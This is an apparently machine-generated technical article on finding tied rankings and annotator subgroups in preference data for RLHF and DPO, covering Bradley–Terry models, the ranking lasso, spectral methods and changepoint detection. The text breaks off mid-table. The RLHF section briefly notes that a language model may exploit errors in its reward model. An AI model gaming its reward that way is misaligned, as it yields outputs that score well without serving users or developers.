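# Finding hidden rankings and subgroups in preference data before training language models

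## Preference data and the structure it can hide

Preference data record which of two or more responses to the same prompt an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another model, judged better. Developers train language models on these records because much of what they want from a model, such as a polite tone or a sensible refusal, is easier to recognise than to write out. Most training methods treat every judgement in a dataset as a noisy reading of one ranking. That assumption can fail because some responses may be equally good, so that any order between them is an accident of the sample. It can also fail because annotators may fall into subgroups with different rankings, which a method that fits a single ranking will blend together. Statisticians who study sports results and elections have tools for both situations, though it is less clear how well those tools apply to prompts and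 responses.

### How labels become a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure that much later work follows. The researchers hired and screened about 40 contractors, then asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise labels, so a ranking of nine gives 36. The training set for this step had 33,000 prompts.

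Developers then train a reward model on the labels. They replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, the response's score, and train the whole model to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. Next, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model itself so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model instead of improving. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

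### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If items i and j have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

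The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. The data can therefore determine scores only up to a constant, which analysts choose by convention (by setting the mean to zero, for example). For language models, annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so one could add a different constant for each prompt and still predict the same labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the zero level of a reward as arbitrary for each prompt for this reason. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

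Maximum likelihood fitting starts from any set of scores, computes how probable they make the labels that annotators gave, and adjusts the scores until that probability is as high as possible. Each upset moves the two items' scores closer together, while each expected win moves them slightly further apart. The scores do not always settle on finite values. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical condition from 1957 for when they do: however the items are split into two sets, each set must contain an item that has beaten something in the other. An item that has never lost violates this condition, and its fitted score grows without bound. A penalty on large scores keeps the fitted scores finite.

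Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same model but skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning objective above, whose best solution has a known form. Turned around, that form expresses the score of response y to prompt x through the language model itself:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

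Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Developers put the resulting difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the language model to the labels by maximum likelihood. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but its loss also has no term for who gave the label.

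For rankings of three or more items there is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top by repeated choice:

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{s_{i_j}}}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{k} e^{s_{i_\ell}}}$$

If the exponentials are treated as weights, and A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, then A comes first with probability 3/6. B then beats C for second place with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 1/3. The reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5, or 1/15. The model assumes that the odds of A against B stay at 3 to 2 whichever other items are included, which is doubtful when some items are near copies. If two responses are equally good and someone adds a rewording of one of them, the model gives each of the three a third of the first places, so the two near-identical texts now take two thirds between them.

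### Disagreement as noise

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which human choices would follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It assumes that each response has a single true score, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total, and that the differences between these biases are independent draws from a standard logistic distribution.

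In this derivation, the noise is the disagreement between annotators. This is harmless as long as their biases are unrelated from one comparison to the next. But if a third of the annotators like long answers, they will favour them on prompt after prompt, and independence fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes a common partial fix that multiplies the score gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator. Positive values allow some annotators to be more erratic than others, but the model still gives everyone the same favourite.

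Agreement rates alone do not distinguish noise from persistent disagreement among annotators. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that all comparisons are alike, that figure could come from annotators who share one ranking and pick the better response 84% of the time, or from perfectly consistent annotators of whom 16% always take the opposite side. Telling these cases apart requires several labels from the same annotator.

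### Item groups and subgroups in one table

The table below gives invented scores for four responses to one request for an explanation. Response D has score 0 for everyone, which fixes the constant.

| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | One score fitted to all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| B: short, correct, other wording | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
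| C: long, correct | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| D: wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B form an item group because their scores are equal for every annotator. Annotators 1 and 2 form a subgroup that likes short answers, and annotators 3 and 4 form a subgroup that likes long ones.

If we pool the labels, with equally many from each person, A wins exactly half of its comparisons with C, because annotators 1 and 2 pick A 88% of the time and the other two pick it 12% of the time. A beats D 98% of the time in one subgroup and 88% in the other, or about 93% overall, and C has the same win rates against D with the subgroups swapped. A single Bradley–Terry model that scores A, B and C equally, 2.6 above D, reproduces all these pooled win rates. No annotator gives any item a score of 2.6, and the plain average is 3, because pooling averages the win probabilities and not the scores. Because the model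 misses the annotator subgroups, it also places C in an item group with A and B, which is false for all four annotators. No check on the pooled win rates could catch this error, since the model fits them perfectly.

The average still misrepresents both subgroups when one is larger. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and argues that training would optimize for directness. With those shares in the table, A beats C in 58% of labels. This gives a fitted gap of 0.3, although the true gap is 2 in favor of A for the larger group and 2 in favor of C for the smaller one. A model that simply maximizes the fitted score gives everyone the short answer.

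A mixture model is the formal alternative. It assumes H hidden sets of scores, and gives set h a weight $w_h$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h \, \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i^{(h)}-s_j^{(h)})}}$$

The table describes a mixture of two sets of scores, each with weight one half. A set can be drawn once per annotator, so that all of a person's labels come from the same scores, or drawn again for each label. Drawing once per annotator makes each person's labels correlated, because someone who picks the short answer A over C will tend to pick other short answers too. This correlation can't be seen in anonymous labels, which don't record who gave them.

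Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single model fitted to mixed labels ranks items by Borda count, the average probability that an item beats the others, given unlimited data on uniformly random pairs. They also showed that pooling does no damage if the hidden differences act like independent, reasonably well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every item. The fitted order then matches the order of average utility.

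The paper's main example violates this condition. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Showing it provides an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so training teaches the chatbot to omit it. Comparisons record which option a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, and the paper proves that no deterministic method using only these labels can always recover the average benefit.

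The same authors found a blend of this kind in real data, though the division came from the labeling instructions and not from the people. Labelers judged half of the dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The authors tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

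### Looking for structure before training

"Before training" means that an analyst looks for groups in the labels, the annotators' identities or features of the text before anyone trains a reward model or a language model on the findings. The search may involve fitting a small statistical model. *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model* (2025), for instance, sorts tennis players into clusters with tied ranks using only match results. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead uses text features to sort preference data into topic clusters. It then measures which response traits the labels favour in each cluster, keeping only effects that have the same direction in both halves of a split dataset. These effects may hint at subgroups but do not identify their members.

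The alternative is to fit the groups and the model together. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sets up the learning task so that the same process fits the model's parameters and assigns annotators to clusters. Many joint methods use expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting each group's model. Joint fitting can use the text to help group annotators, but trying each grouping takes as much computation as fitting the model inside the loop. Groups found beforehand are easy to inspect and work equally well with RLHF and DPO, but training does not correct wrong assignments.

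Researchers group annotators because each person provides too little data. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, explain that one reward model for everybody is biased when tastes differ, while a model per person has too few labels to be accurate. A model per cluster is a compromise between the two. A simulation in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) has three groups of 20 artificial raters, who favour concise, detailed or technical answers with 80 to 85% consistency. Each rater judges only 15 to 18 prompts, which is too few to train a good reward model. But if the groups' tastes were already known and each label compared a concise answer with a detailed one, a simple majority over 15 labels would misidentify which of the two a rater with 85% consistency prefers less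 than one time in a thousand. Real annotators may not divide so neatly.

### Fixed items and scores computed from text

Most ranking theory concerns a fixed list of items that are compared many times. Language-model evaluation sometimes fits this description. Sun and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, which had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. Each model had appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, so giving each its own score is not a problem.

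In reward model data, each prompt–response pair typically appears in one comparison, so N pairs come with N/2 labels, while estimating N separate scores needs on the order of N log N. For 100,000 responses, that means 50,000 labels when roughly a million are needed, ignoring constants. InstructGPT's rankings are denser, with up to eight comparisons per response, but those all come from a single labeling task. More labels of the same kind would not help much either. Labelers never compare responses to different prompts, so the comparisons form thousands of disconnected groups. In a group with two responses and one label, the winner has no losses, so its fitted score grows without bound.

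Reward models compute scores from features of the text instead of estimating a separate score for each response. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum $s(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers by which a language model represents the prompt and response (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). Every label then helps to estimate the same weights $\eta$, and the model can score responses that no annotator has seen. However, the quality of the scores depends on how well the features capture what annotators care about. Sun and colleagues proved that the error of a neural-network version shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, if the true preference probabilities vary smoothly with the features. Their error bound shrinks much more slowly when there are more features, so with thousands of features it gives only a weak guarantee unless the preferences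 are extremely smooth.

This difference matters more for finding equally strong items than for finding subgroups of annotators. Many results are available to test whether two tennis players or chatbots are equally strong, but when two responses each appeared only once, calling them equally strong is mostly a claim about the fitted function. The same annotator may label hundreds of prompts, so if the dataset records identities, annotators form a fixed list observed many times, much as ranking theory assumes of its items. However, annotators seldom label the same pairs, so comparing them usually still requires features of the text.

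## Grouping items of equal strength

Two equally good responses rarely win equally often. If annotators compare them 21 times, one must win more often, and a ranking will list it higher. About a third of the time the count will be 11 to 10, so changing a single label would reverse the order. Ten equally good items can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and more data will not reveal the correct order because there isn't one.

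Statisticians deal with this by letting items tie. Their methods estimate the scores and, at the same time, which items share a score. This removes distinctions that the data can't support. It can also make the scores more accurate, because a comparison involving one item in a group helps to estimate the score the whole group shares.

### The ranking lasso

An early method of this kind is the ranking lasso, which Masarotto and Varin (2012), in *The Ranking Lasso and Its Application to Sport Tournaments*, proposed for sports leagues. It starts from the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood $\ell$, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed results, and adds a charge for every difference between two scores:

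$$\min_s \; -\ell(s) + \lambda \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|s_i - s_j|$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge, and the weights $w_{ij}$ let it differ between pairs. (The full model also has a term for home advantage.)

With two items, $w=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the fit behaves as if two wins moved from the leader to the other item, or just enough to level them if that takes fewer. A result of 12 to 9 becomes an exact tie. A result of 13 to 8 becomes 11 to 10, which gives a score gap of 0.10 instead of the 0.49 from ordinary maximum likelihood. Penalizing squared differences would not produce ties, because the penalty's pull weakens as the gap closes, while the pull of an absolute-difference penalty stays constant.

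The penalty also shrinks gaps that are clearly real. A result of 20 to 1 is fitted as if it were 18 to 3, which reduces the gap from 3.00 to 1.79. Masarotto and Varin warn that this bias can persist however many matches the teams play. They therefore fit the ordinary model first and set each weight to one divided by the fitted gap, so that small gaps are penalized heavily and large ones lightly. In the two-item example, 13 to 8 now becomes a tie, while 20 to 1 keeps a gap of 2.45. A team that has won or lost every match has no finite score in the ordinary fit, so they add a very small penalty on squared differences at that stage.

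Related lasso methods only penalize differences between neighbours, which works when the quantities have a natural order, such as measurements along a line. The order of items in a ranking isn't known in advance, so Masarotto and Varin penalize the differences between all pairs. For the 32 teams of the National Football League (NFL), that means 496 differences between team scores, and much of their paper concerns how to do the computation reliably.

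Masarotto and Varin choose the $\lambda$ that minimizes an information criterion, which decreases as the fit improves and increases with each distinct group. For the 256 matches of the 2010–2011 NFL season, the Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 per group and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds about 5.5. AIC gave nine groups and BIC gave seven. The table shows six of the teams under BIC. Its last column gives the scores they re-estimated without the penalty after fixing the groups.

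| Team | Wins–losses | Ordinary score | Teams in its group | Penalized score | Refitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 14–2 | 2.59 | 1 | 1.13 | 2.54 |
| Green Bay | 10–6 | 0.91 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Miami | 7–9 | 0.19 | 5 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| Kansas City | 10–6 | −0.16 | 18 | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| Denver | 4–12 | −1.54 | 18 | −0.12 | −0.63 |
| Carolina | 2–14 | −2.02 | 1 | −0.74 | −1.86 |

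More than half the league ends up in one group. The ordinary scores give Kansas City an 80% chance of beating Denver on neutral ground, but the grouped model treats the match as even. It seems unlikely that 18 professional teams were equal. Each team played only 16 matches, and adding another group did not improve the fit enough to outweigh BIC's penalty. A shared group therefore means there was too little evidence to separate the items, which is weaker than evidence that they are equal.

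Grouping can widen the gap between two teams with close scores if they fall on opposite sides of a group boundary. Under the ordinary scores, Miami is a 59% favourite over Kansas City (it had the worse record but played harder opponents). After grouping and refitting, Miami becomes a 72% favourite, because Kansas City now shares a score with many weaker teams. Grouping set 169 of the 496 differences between teams to zero. Masarotto and Varin nevertheless report that the method predicts results significantly better than ordinary maximum likelihood does.

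### Scores from a random walk

The more recent work on item groups mostly estimates scores in a different way, known as the spectral method. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, describe a version of it for scores that change over time. The idea is easiest to follow on a small dataset without dates. Suppose annotators compare four responses to one prompt, 20 times for each pair, with these invented results:

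| Wins of row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| B | 9 | – | 15 | 15 |
| C | 4 | 5 | – | 9 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 11 | – |

An imaginary walker moves between the four responses. At each step, it picks one of the four at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that response won against the current one. From A, the walker picks C a quarter of the time and then moves with probability 4/20, so the chance of going from A to C is 5%, while the chance of going from C to A is 20%. The walker therefore drifts toward responses that win, and in the long run spends 40% of the time at A, 35% at B, 14% at D and 11% at C.

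These shares estimate the exponentials of the scores, scaled so that they add up to 1. Call the scaled value an item's strength, $\pi_i$. In the Bradley–Terry model j beats i with probability $\pi_j/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. If the walker spends a share $\pi_i$ of the time at i, the traffic from i to j is proportional to

$$\pi_i \cdot \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

and this expression stays the same when i and j trade places. Traffic in the two directions cancels for every pair, so the shares no longer change. With real data the win rates are only estimates, and the long-run shares are then estimates of the strengths. The word "spectral" refers to the way an analyst computes them, as an eigenvector of the matrix of moving probabilities.

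For dated comparisons, Tian and colleagues give each time t its own matrix, in which recent or soon-to-come comparisons count for more:

$$P_{ij}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_k y_{ij}(t_k)\,K_h(t,t_k)}{\sum_k K_h(t,t_k)}$$

Here n is the number of items, $y_{ij}(t_k)$ is 1 if j beat i at time $t_k$ and 0 otherwise, and the kernel $K_h$ is a weight that decreases with distance from t, at a rate set by the bandwidth h. When all comparisons have equal weight, the formula gives the simple walk above. If each pair has M comparisons, the relative error of the estimated strengths is at most of the order $\sqrt{1/(nMh)} + h^2$. A larger h reduces the first term by using more comparisons, but increases the second by averaging over changes in strength.

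The spectral method is attractive mainly because it needs little computation. It solves one system of linear equations, while maximum likelihood searches for the best scores step by step. A new comparison between two items changes only two rows of the matrix, and Tian and colleagues give an exact formula for updating the strengths without solving the whole system again.

### Finding the groups and pooling their comparisons

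Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, combined this walk with a penalty like the one in the ranking lasso. They choose strengths that minimize

$$\frac12\int_0^T \lVert \pi(t)-P^\top(t)\,\pi(t)\rVert^2\,dt \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lVert\pi_i-\pi_{i+1}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\pi_i-\tilde\pi_{i+1}\rVert}$$

while keeping their sum at 1. The first part is zero when the strengths are exactly the walker's long-run shares. The second part charges for the difference between each item and the next one in a list, and divides by the same difference in the ungrouped estimates $\tilde\pi$, so that once again small gaps attract a heavy charge. The double bars measure the size of a difference over the whole period. Two items therefore tie only if they stay close throughout, and it isn't enough for them to have the same average.

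With 20 items, this penalty has 19 terms, while the ranking lasso would have 190. Using fewer terms depends on putting the items in the right order first. In their theory, Lu and colleagues number the items so that each group occupies consecutive places, which requires knowing the groups. In their experiments, they estimate the order at time 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably by sorting the ungrouped strengths at that moment. A wrong order within a group does no harm, but if an item from another group falls in the middle, the method can join the two halves only by including that item too.

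To solve the problem, Lu and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the differences $\theta_i=\pi_i-\pi_{i+1}$. The n−1 differences determine all n strengths, because the strengths have to add up to 1. The task becomes a linear regression with a penalty:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac12\lVert Y-X\theta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lVert\theta_i\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\theta_i\rVert}$$

where X and Y come from the matrices $P(t)$. Statisticians know this form as the adaptive group lasso and have efficient algorithms for it. The "group" in that name isn't a group of items. It is the set of values that one difference takes at successive times, which the regression either sets to zero all together or keeps. A difference of zero ties two neighbouring items, and any other value marks a boundary between groups. The resemblance to ordinary regression is partly superficial, as Lu and colleagues point out,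 because X is itself computed from the noisy comparisons. Their proofs have to control that extra randomness.

The penalty still shrinks the gaps between groups, so the method then refits the strengths. It keeps the groups, discards the penalized strengths and treats each group as a single item. For each pair of groups, it pools all comparisons between their members, then runs the walk again on the groups.

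In the four-response example, sorting by strength gives the order A, B, D, C. Suppose the penalty ties A with B and D with C. The four kinds of comparison between the groups (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) then become one, in which the stronger group won 60 of 80. Comparisons within a group no longer count. Because the four strengths must add up to 1, grouping reduces the free numbers to estimate from three to one. The walker spends three quarters of the time in the stronger group, so A and B each get a strength of 0.375, and C and D each get 0.125. The estimated win rate of A over C now uses 80 comparisons instead of only the 20 direct ones, which halves its standard error from 9.7 to 4.8 percentage points. If A and B are not truly equal, grouping them reduces noise but adds bias.

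### Results with known groups

Lu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with items split in the ratio 3:3:4 into three groups whose strengths vary over time. In one simulation, the groups have strengths of roughly 2, 1 and 0.25 times the average and never cross. In the other, the top group stays strongest while the lower two overtake each other. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated strengths over 500 repetitions. The static method groups items in the same general way but ignores the dates.

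| Simulation | Items | No grouping | Grouped, no refit | Grouped and refitted | Static grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups never cross | 20 | 0.1277 | 0.0586 | 0.0466 | 0.1083 |
| Groups never cross | 50 | 0.0684 | 0.0421 | 0.0375 | 0.1079 |
| Two groups cross | 20 | 0.1208 | 0.0494 | 0.0359 | 0.2168 |
| Two groups cross | 50 | 0.0606 | 0.0291 | 0.0250 | 0.2167 |

With 20 items, grouping and refitting together reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 in the first simulation and 3.4 in the second. Most of the reduction came from the penalty, before any refit. The method kept together at least 99.95% of the pairs of items that belonged in the same group and separated at least 99.99% of the pairs that belonged in different groups.

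When two groups crossed, the static method separated only 63.64% of the pairs that belonged apart, which is the result of always merging those two groups. Twenty items in groups of six, six and eight form 132 pairs that belong apart, and 48 of these are between the two groups that cross, so merging them leaves 84 of 132 correct. Averaged over the whole period, the two groups have strengths of about 0.63 and 0.52 times the overall average, so a method that ignores dates has little information to separate them. The static method's error was also higher than with no grouping at all, although the merger is only part of the reason. Even when the groups never crossed and it found them almost perfectly, its error was 0.1083, because it fits constant strengths to items that change.

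Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares two orderings pair by pair and equals 1 when they agree completely. For 20 items whose groups never cross, it was 0.9998 after refitting and 0.8330 without grouping. A ranking that put all 132 between-group pairs in the right order but also ordered the 58 truly tied pairs would score 0.8335 on the usual version of tau that adjusts for ties. For 50 items, the same calculation gives 0.8207, exactly the paper's figure for the ungrouped method. So the ungrouped method seems to have ordered the groups correctly nearly every time and scored lower only because it did not declare ties. The improvement in tau therefore depends mostly on whether a correct ranking must include ties. When two groups crossed, tau for 20 items was 0.9484 after refitting and 0.7565 without grouping. The second figure is below 0.8335, so the ungrouped method also put some between-group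 pairs in the wrong order.

These simulations suit the method because the data contain three distinct groups, and each item's strength differs from its group's curve by less than 1% of the average strength. Even in the crossing simulation, the sorting step is easy because the groups' strengths at time 0.001 are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1 times the average. Sorting the items at a moment when two groups cross would have mixed those groups together.

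For real data, the correct groups are unknown. Lu and colleagues applied the method to five seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), after dividing them at the points where the groups appeared to change. In the first stretch, their method and the static one each found seven groups, but with different members. In the last stretch, the static method found only three. The paper's evidence for its grouping is that teams in the same group have similar win rates against the rest of the league. This is reassuring, but it would also be true of many slightly different groupings.

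### When the guarantee holds

Lu and colleagues prove that the chance of recovering exactly the right groups approaches 1 as the number of items and comparisons increases, if strengths change smoothly, the groups are of comparable size, and the ratio between the strengths of the strongest and weakest items stays below a fixed limit. The estimation error must also be much smaller than the gaps between groups and much larger than the gaps within them. They also assume, for simplicity, that every pair is compared the same number of times.

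The last condition allows members of a group to have different scores, as the paper emphasizes, but the differences must be very small. Suppose there are 20 items in three groups, with 400 comparisons per pair and a bandwidth of 0.05, which puts about 20 comparisons per pair inside the kernel's window. If we ignore constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, gaps between groups have to be well above 15% of the average strength, and gaps within a group well below 0.4%. For items of about average strength, these thresholds correspond to win rates of roughly 53.5% and 50.1%. The theorem does not cover pairs whose gaps fall between the two thresholds. If response quality varies continuously, as it may well do for language models, there will be many such pairs, and any boundary the method draws through them will be partly a result of the penalty.

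The limit on the ratio of strengths does not hold when one response always loses or always wins. A random walk that reaches an unbeaten item never leaves it. Tian and colleagues avoid this by adding a small probability of jumping to any item at random. This gives an answer, but not a reliable estimate of how much better the unbeaten item is.

The ranking lasso penalizes differences between scores, while Lu and colleagues penalize differences between strengths. Items with strengths 0.40 and 0.20 have the same 2 to 1 odds, and the same score gap of 0.69, as items with strengths 0.02 and 0.01. But merging the weak pair changes the strengths much less and so worsens the fit much less, while the weighted penalty is about the same for both pairs. Weak items will therefore merge more readily than strong ones with the same odds between them. This may not matter to someone who only wants the best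 response, but it does if the groups are supposed to describe the whole list.

Missing pairs are the most common problem in practice. If no annotator compared A with C, the formula for $P_{AC}$ divides zero by zero. The ranking lasso handles missing pairs better because a pair that was never compared adds no term to the likelihood. In the NFL season that Masarotto and Varin analyzed, at most 256 of the 496 possible pairs of teams met. The likelihood still requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the items.

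### Estimating how many groups there are

Penalty methods return a single grouping that depends on $\lambda$, while a Bayesian method assigns a probability to each possible grouping. *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model* gives every item in a cluster the same strength and treats the number of clusters as unknown.

The computation starts with each item in its own cluster, then repeats a cycle thousands of times. Each cycle goes through the items one at a time. It removes the item from its cluster and calculates how well the item's wins and losses would fit in each existing cluster and in a new one. It multiplies each result by a prior weight, then assigns the item to a cluster drawn at random with probability proportional to these products. Each cycle also deletes empty clusters and redraws the clusters' strengths. At the end, an analyst can count how often two items shared a cluster,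 or how often there were exactly four clusters.

The prior strongly favours joining large clusters. With the settings for 105 tennis players and four existing clusters, the prior odds that a player joins a cluster of 30 rather than starting a new one are about 250 to 1. The expected number of clusters before any match results is about 2, but the prior is spread widely enough for the data to support many more. Like BIC, this prior will tend to merge items when data are scarce, but an analyst can see how uncertain each merger is. For example, the ranking lasso puts Kansas City and Denver in the same group, while a Bayesian analysis would also give the probability that they belong together.

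In most of the 23 tennis seasons from 2000 to 2022, the top 105 players fell into three or four tiers. The clustered model predicted matches better than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, even though most pairs of players never met in a given season. In simulations where the clustered model was correct, it recovered the true number of clusters. On a laptop, 10,000 cycles took 21 seconds for 100 items, about five minutes for 1,000, and two hours for 5,000 items with about 250,000 compared pairs.

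The same paper describes a closely related method, the rank-clustering method of Pearce and Erosheva (2025), which uses a spike-and-slab prior to fuse nearby strengths. This prior puts some probability on two strengths being exactly equal and spreads the rest over all other possibilities. The method is like a Bayesian version of the ranking lasso because it pulls strengths together, whereas the block model assigns items to clusters directly.

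### Which language-model data are suitable

The candidate responses to a single prompt can serve as the fixed list of items that these methods need, if enough people vote on them. At 20 votes per pair, nine responses would need 720 votes, whereas InstructGPT's labelers supplied one label per pair. Collecting 720 votes for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take almost 24 million votes, which is infeasible. A developer could do it for a few dozen prompts, though, for example to check whether a reward model gives equal scores to responses that people consider equal.

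Even 20 votes per pair can be too few to detect subtle differences. An analyst needs about 200 direct comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that one response wins 60% of the time rather than 50%. Indirect comparisons through other responses help, as does pooling data once some groups are clear.

A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena is a more natural fit. Its votes average about 200 per pair of models, and all of these methods can easily handle 130 items. Tied ranks would also keep readers from treating a one-place difference as meaningful. However, two separately trained models are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so much data even very small gaps become detectable. Whether two models are close enough to treat as equal then depends on the purpose, and can't be determined by using BIC or a prior.

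A leaderboard also mixes votes from many users, so subgroups can produce false ties, as with short and long answers in the earlier example. To guard against this, one can first look for subgroups of annotators and then group the items separately within each.

So far, the real data in the papers on the ranking lasso, the dynamic spectral method, its grouped version and the block model all come from sport, not language models. Lu and colleagues mention RLHF as a reason to study preference data, but they test their method on simulations and basketball. They list as future work two extensions that language-model data would need: using contextual information, such as the prompt, and handling comparisons among more than two candidates. Jeon and Choi (2016) have already made the second extension for the ranking lasso, using the Luce model of choice among several options, on which the Plackett–Luce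 model builds.

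## Detecting when the groups change

Lu and colleagues' grouping method lets scores change over time but keeps every item in the same group. This may be harmless over a few weeks, but items can change groups over months, and an analysis that treats all the data as one sample can then produce ties that never existed.

Suppose users compare three chatbots for a year, with equally many votes in each half. Halfway through, an update raises A's score from 0 to 2 and another lowers B's from 2 to 0, while C stays at 1. A beats B 12% of the time before the updates and 88% afterwards. Over the whole year, A wins half of its comparisons with B, and both win half of theirs with C. These pooled results are exactly what three equally good chatbots would produce, although no two of them were equal on any day. Pooling votes over time hides these changes in the same way that pooling votes from different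 annotators hides subgroups. Changes over time are easier to separate out because most datasets record dates.

Letting the scores change over time would separate these three, but fixed groups would still prevent some useful pooling. If two items have equal scores through June and different scores afterwards, an analysis of the whole year has to put them in separate groups from January, so it can't pool their data from the first six months.

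### Charging for groups and for periods

Lu and colleagues therefore add a step that divides the data into periods and groups the items separately within each. The analyst first lists candidate dates on which groups might have changed. The method then chooses the division $\mathcal P$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{I\in\mathcal P} L(I)\;+\;\gamma_1\sum_{I\in\mathcal P}|\hat G(I)|\,|I|\;+\;\gamma_2\,|\mathcal P|$$

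Here $L(I)$ measures the lack of fit in period $I$ as the negative log-likelihood, averaged over pairs and summed over time. $|\hat G(I)|$ is the number of groups found in the period, $|I|$ is the period's length, and $|\mathcal P|$ is the number of periods. $\gamma_1$ is the penalty for each group per unit of time, and $\gamma_2$ is the penalty for each period.

The method detects changes through its penalty on the number of groups. Suppose A ties with B and C ties with D in the first half of a year, but in the second half A stands alone and B, C and D tie. Each half needs two groups, but the whole year needs three, because only C and D stay together throughout. Whenever membership differs between two phases, combining them takes more groups than at least one of the phases needs alone, so dividing at the right date reduces the penalty. Dividing the period has little effect on fit, since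 smoothly varying scores can follow the data either way. In the paper's proof, the differences in fit are negligible, and the result depends on the number of groups. The method therefore reports no change if one whole group overtakes another without exchanging members.

### A case with three candidate dates

In an example with the four items above, the candidate dates are the ends of the first three quarters. An analyst can use or ignore each date, which gives eight possible ways to divide the year. All eight are built from the same ten intervals: four single quarters, three pairs of neighbouring quarters, two runs of three quarters, and the full year. The analyst fits each interval once.

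Suppose the lack of fit is 0.60 per quarter everywhere, $\gamma_1$ is 0.10 and $\gamma_2$ is 0.05. The total for a single quarter is 0.60 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.85. The total for either half of the year, treated as one period, is 1.65. An interval that crosses the middle of the year has a higher total because it needs three groups. The table shows the division with the lowest total up to the end of each quarter, for each possible length of the last period.

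| Up to the end of | Last period: 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 0.85 | – | – | – | 0.85 |
| Quarter 2 | 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70 | 1.65 | – | – | 1.65 |
| Quarter 3 | 1.65 + 0.85 = 2.50 | 0.85 + 1.85 = 2.70 | 2.75 | – | 2.50 |
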